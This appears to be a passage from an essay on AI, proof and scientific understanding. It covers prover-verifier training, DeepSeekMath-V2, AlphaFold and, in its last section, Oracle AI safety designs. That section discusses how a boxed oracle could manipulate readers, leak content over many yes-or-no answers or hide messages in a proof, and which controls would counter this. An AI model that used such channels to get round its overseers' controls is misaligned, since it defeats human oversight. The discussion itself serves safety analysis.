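*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the work between two models to avoid the legibility tax. The first trains only to get the right answer, and the second learns to rewrite the first model's solutions so that they are easy to check, without changing the answer. The rewritten solution may not follow the first model's reasoning, but in mathematics that does no harm if the new reasoning is valid.

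The Chinese company DeepSeek took another approach with DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025. It rewarded the model for writing complete proofs that a second model judged rigorous, and for honestly pointing out faults in its own work. With many attempts per problem, the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. A proof that nobody can check is not a full success, so clarity and correctness conflict less when the task is to write a proof than when only the final answer counts.

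A proof can be easy to check and still teach little, like the induction proof about odd numbers. These methods reward solutions that a reader can judge correct, even if they don't help the reader solve the next problem. Developers could reward that help directly by testing readers on related problems, but this would take far more work than having a small model check each solution.

### Predictions in science

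Mario Krenn and colleagues opened *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) by imagining an oracle much like Deutsch's that correctly predicts every particle physics experiment, every chemical reaction and the function of every protein. They wrote that it would not satisfy scientists, who would want to understand how it made its predictions.

They distinguish three ways in which AI can contribute to understanding. It can reveal things people could not otherwise observe, suggest ideas that people then develop, or understand something itself and pass this on. They propose a test for the third, in which a student learns a theory from either a human or a machine. If a referee who questions both student and teacher can't tell the machine's explanations from a human expert's, the machine counts as understanding the theory. On this definition, a system that understands can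 also explain, as Litt expects, but a system might make excellent predictions without passing the test.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, takes the sequence of building blocks in a protein and returns a three-dimensional shape, with a confidence score for each part. It doesn't explain why the protein folds that way. Before AlphaFold, finding a single shape could take months or years of laboratory work, and researchers still run those experiments.

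Researchers still determine protein structures by experiment, partly because AlphaFold's predictions contain errors. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared the predictions with data from X-ray experiments, and wrote in their paper's title that the predictions "accelerate but do not replace" experiments. The predicted and measured positions of a protein's backbone typically differed by about 1.0 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with about 0.6 between two measurements of the same protein in different crystals. Some predictions were wrong in places where AlphaFold was very confident, and the version they tested didn't account for other molecules that bind to the protein, such as drugs.

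Researchers who use AlphaFold may even do more experiments. An analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which Google DeepMind publicised in 2025, found that these researchers increased their submissions of new experimentally determined structures by over 40%. This may be because ambitious laboratories adopted the program sooner. AlphaFold also makes some experiments easier, since researchers can use a predicted shape as a starting point for interpreting their X-ray data.

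Predictions can suggest new experiments too. In 2024 Victoria Deneke and colleagues reported using a version of AlphaFold to look for proteins that bind to those already known to help sperm attach to eggs. It predicted that a protein called Tmem81 does. They then bred zebrafish and mice without Tmem81, and the males were infertile.

AlphaFold has therefore prompted laboratory work as well as replacing some of it. But this is only limited evidence against Rav, because an infallible AlphaFold would remove the need to check shapes, and nobody knows how many of those experiments would continue. The work on Tmem81 would still have been necessary, because it aimed to find out what the protein does, which researchers can't determine from its shape alone.

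### A theorem prover as a safer kind of AI

Some AI safety researchers have considered deliberately making a system more like PYTHIAGORA. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) describes an Oracle AI, a highly capable system that can affect the world only by answering questions. Its answers might still manipulate the people who read them. Proposed safeguards include isolating the machine, resetting it after each question, and allowing it to answer only yes or no. Sarma and Hay recommend work on reliable mathematical software as a practical first step, partly because a more general system might otherwise exploit flaws in that software.

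Limiting answers to yes or no is a weak safeguard if people can ask many questions. A million answers could give PYTHIAGORA's users a whole proof, and an untrustworthy system could use the same number of answers to convey something harmful.

Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents a stricter design through an imagined argument between two people. Humans choose a theorem in advance. The AI system sends a proof to a separate checker, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and is then destroyed. Nobody reads the proof. If the axioms and the checker are sound, the system can withhold a proof but can't make a false theorem appear true.

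The safest design destroys the proof and keeps only the yes-or-no verdict, because a proof is a long text that could contain a hidden message or a persuasive trick. But the proof is what mathematicians most want from a machine, and people who want to learn from it have to accept some of the risk.

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the sceptic agrees that this design might be safe but calls it useless, because learning that the Riemann hypothesis is provable would not protect anybody from other powerful AI systems. The sceptic says that most of the work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, is thinking up theorems. Such a machine would have put some areas of mathematics decades ahead, but the institute's field only a week or a month ahead. A system that could also suggest theorems would be more useful, but its suggestions could influence how people design later AI systems,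 so it would no longer be safe.

*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* offers twenty uses, including unbreakable encryption, better computer chips and a chatbot that is provably "helpful, harmless and honest". Its imagined oracle accepts problems in ordinary mathematical language and translates them into formal ones. Commenters objected that this assumes the hardest part is already done, because most of the twenty problems have no formal statement. One commenter said people had been trying for years to state just the problem of getting an AI system to make diamonds and nothing else. The author replied that the list was meant only to refute the claim that theorem provers would not help at all, and that perhaps two or three of the uses were practical.

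The objection is weaker for software, where people can state some important requirements exactly. "This program never opens a file without permission" can be a theorem about the program's code, but "This program never harms anybody" can't be one until somebody defines harm and describes how the program affects the world. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed that developers of powerful AI write a mathematical model of the world and a formal specification of safety, then prove that the system meets the specification. A proof assistant could check the proof but not whether the model and the specification were right. Even in mathematics, where terms are far more precise than "harm", experts have had to correct 291 formal statements in one collection of problems.
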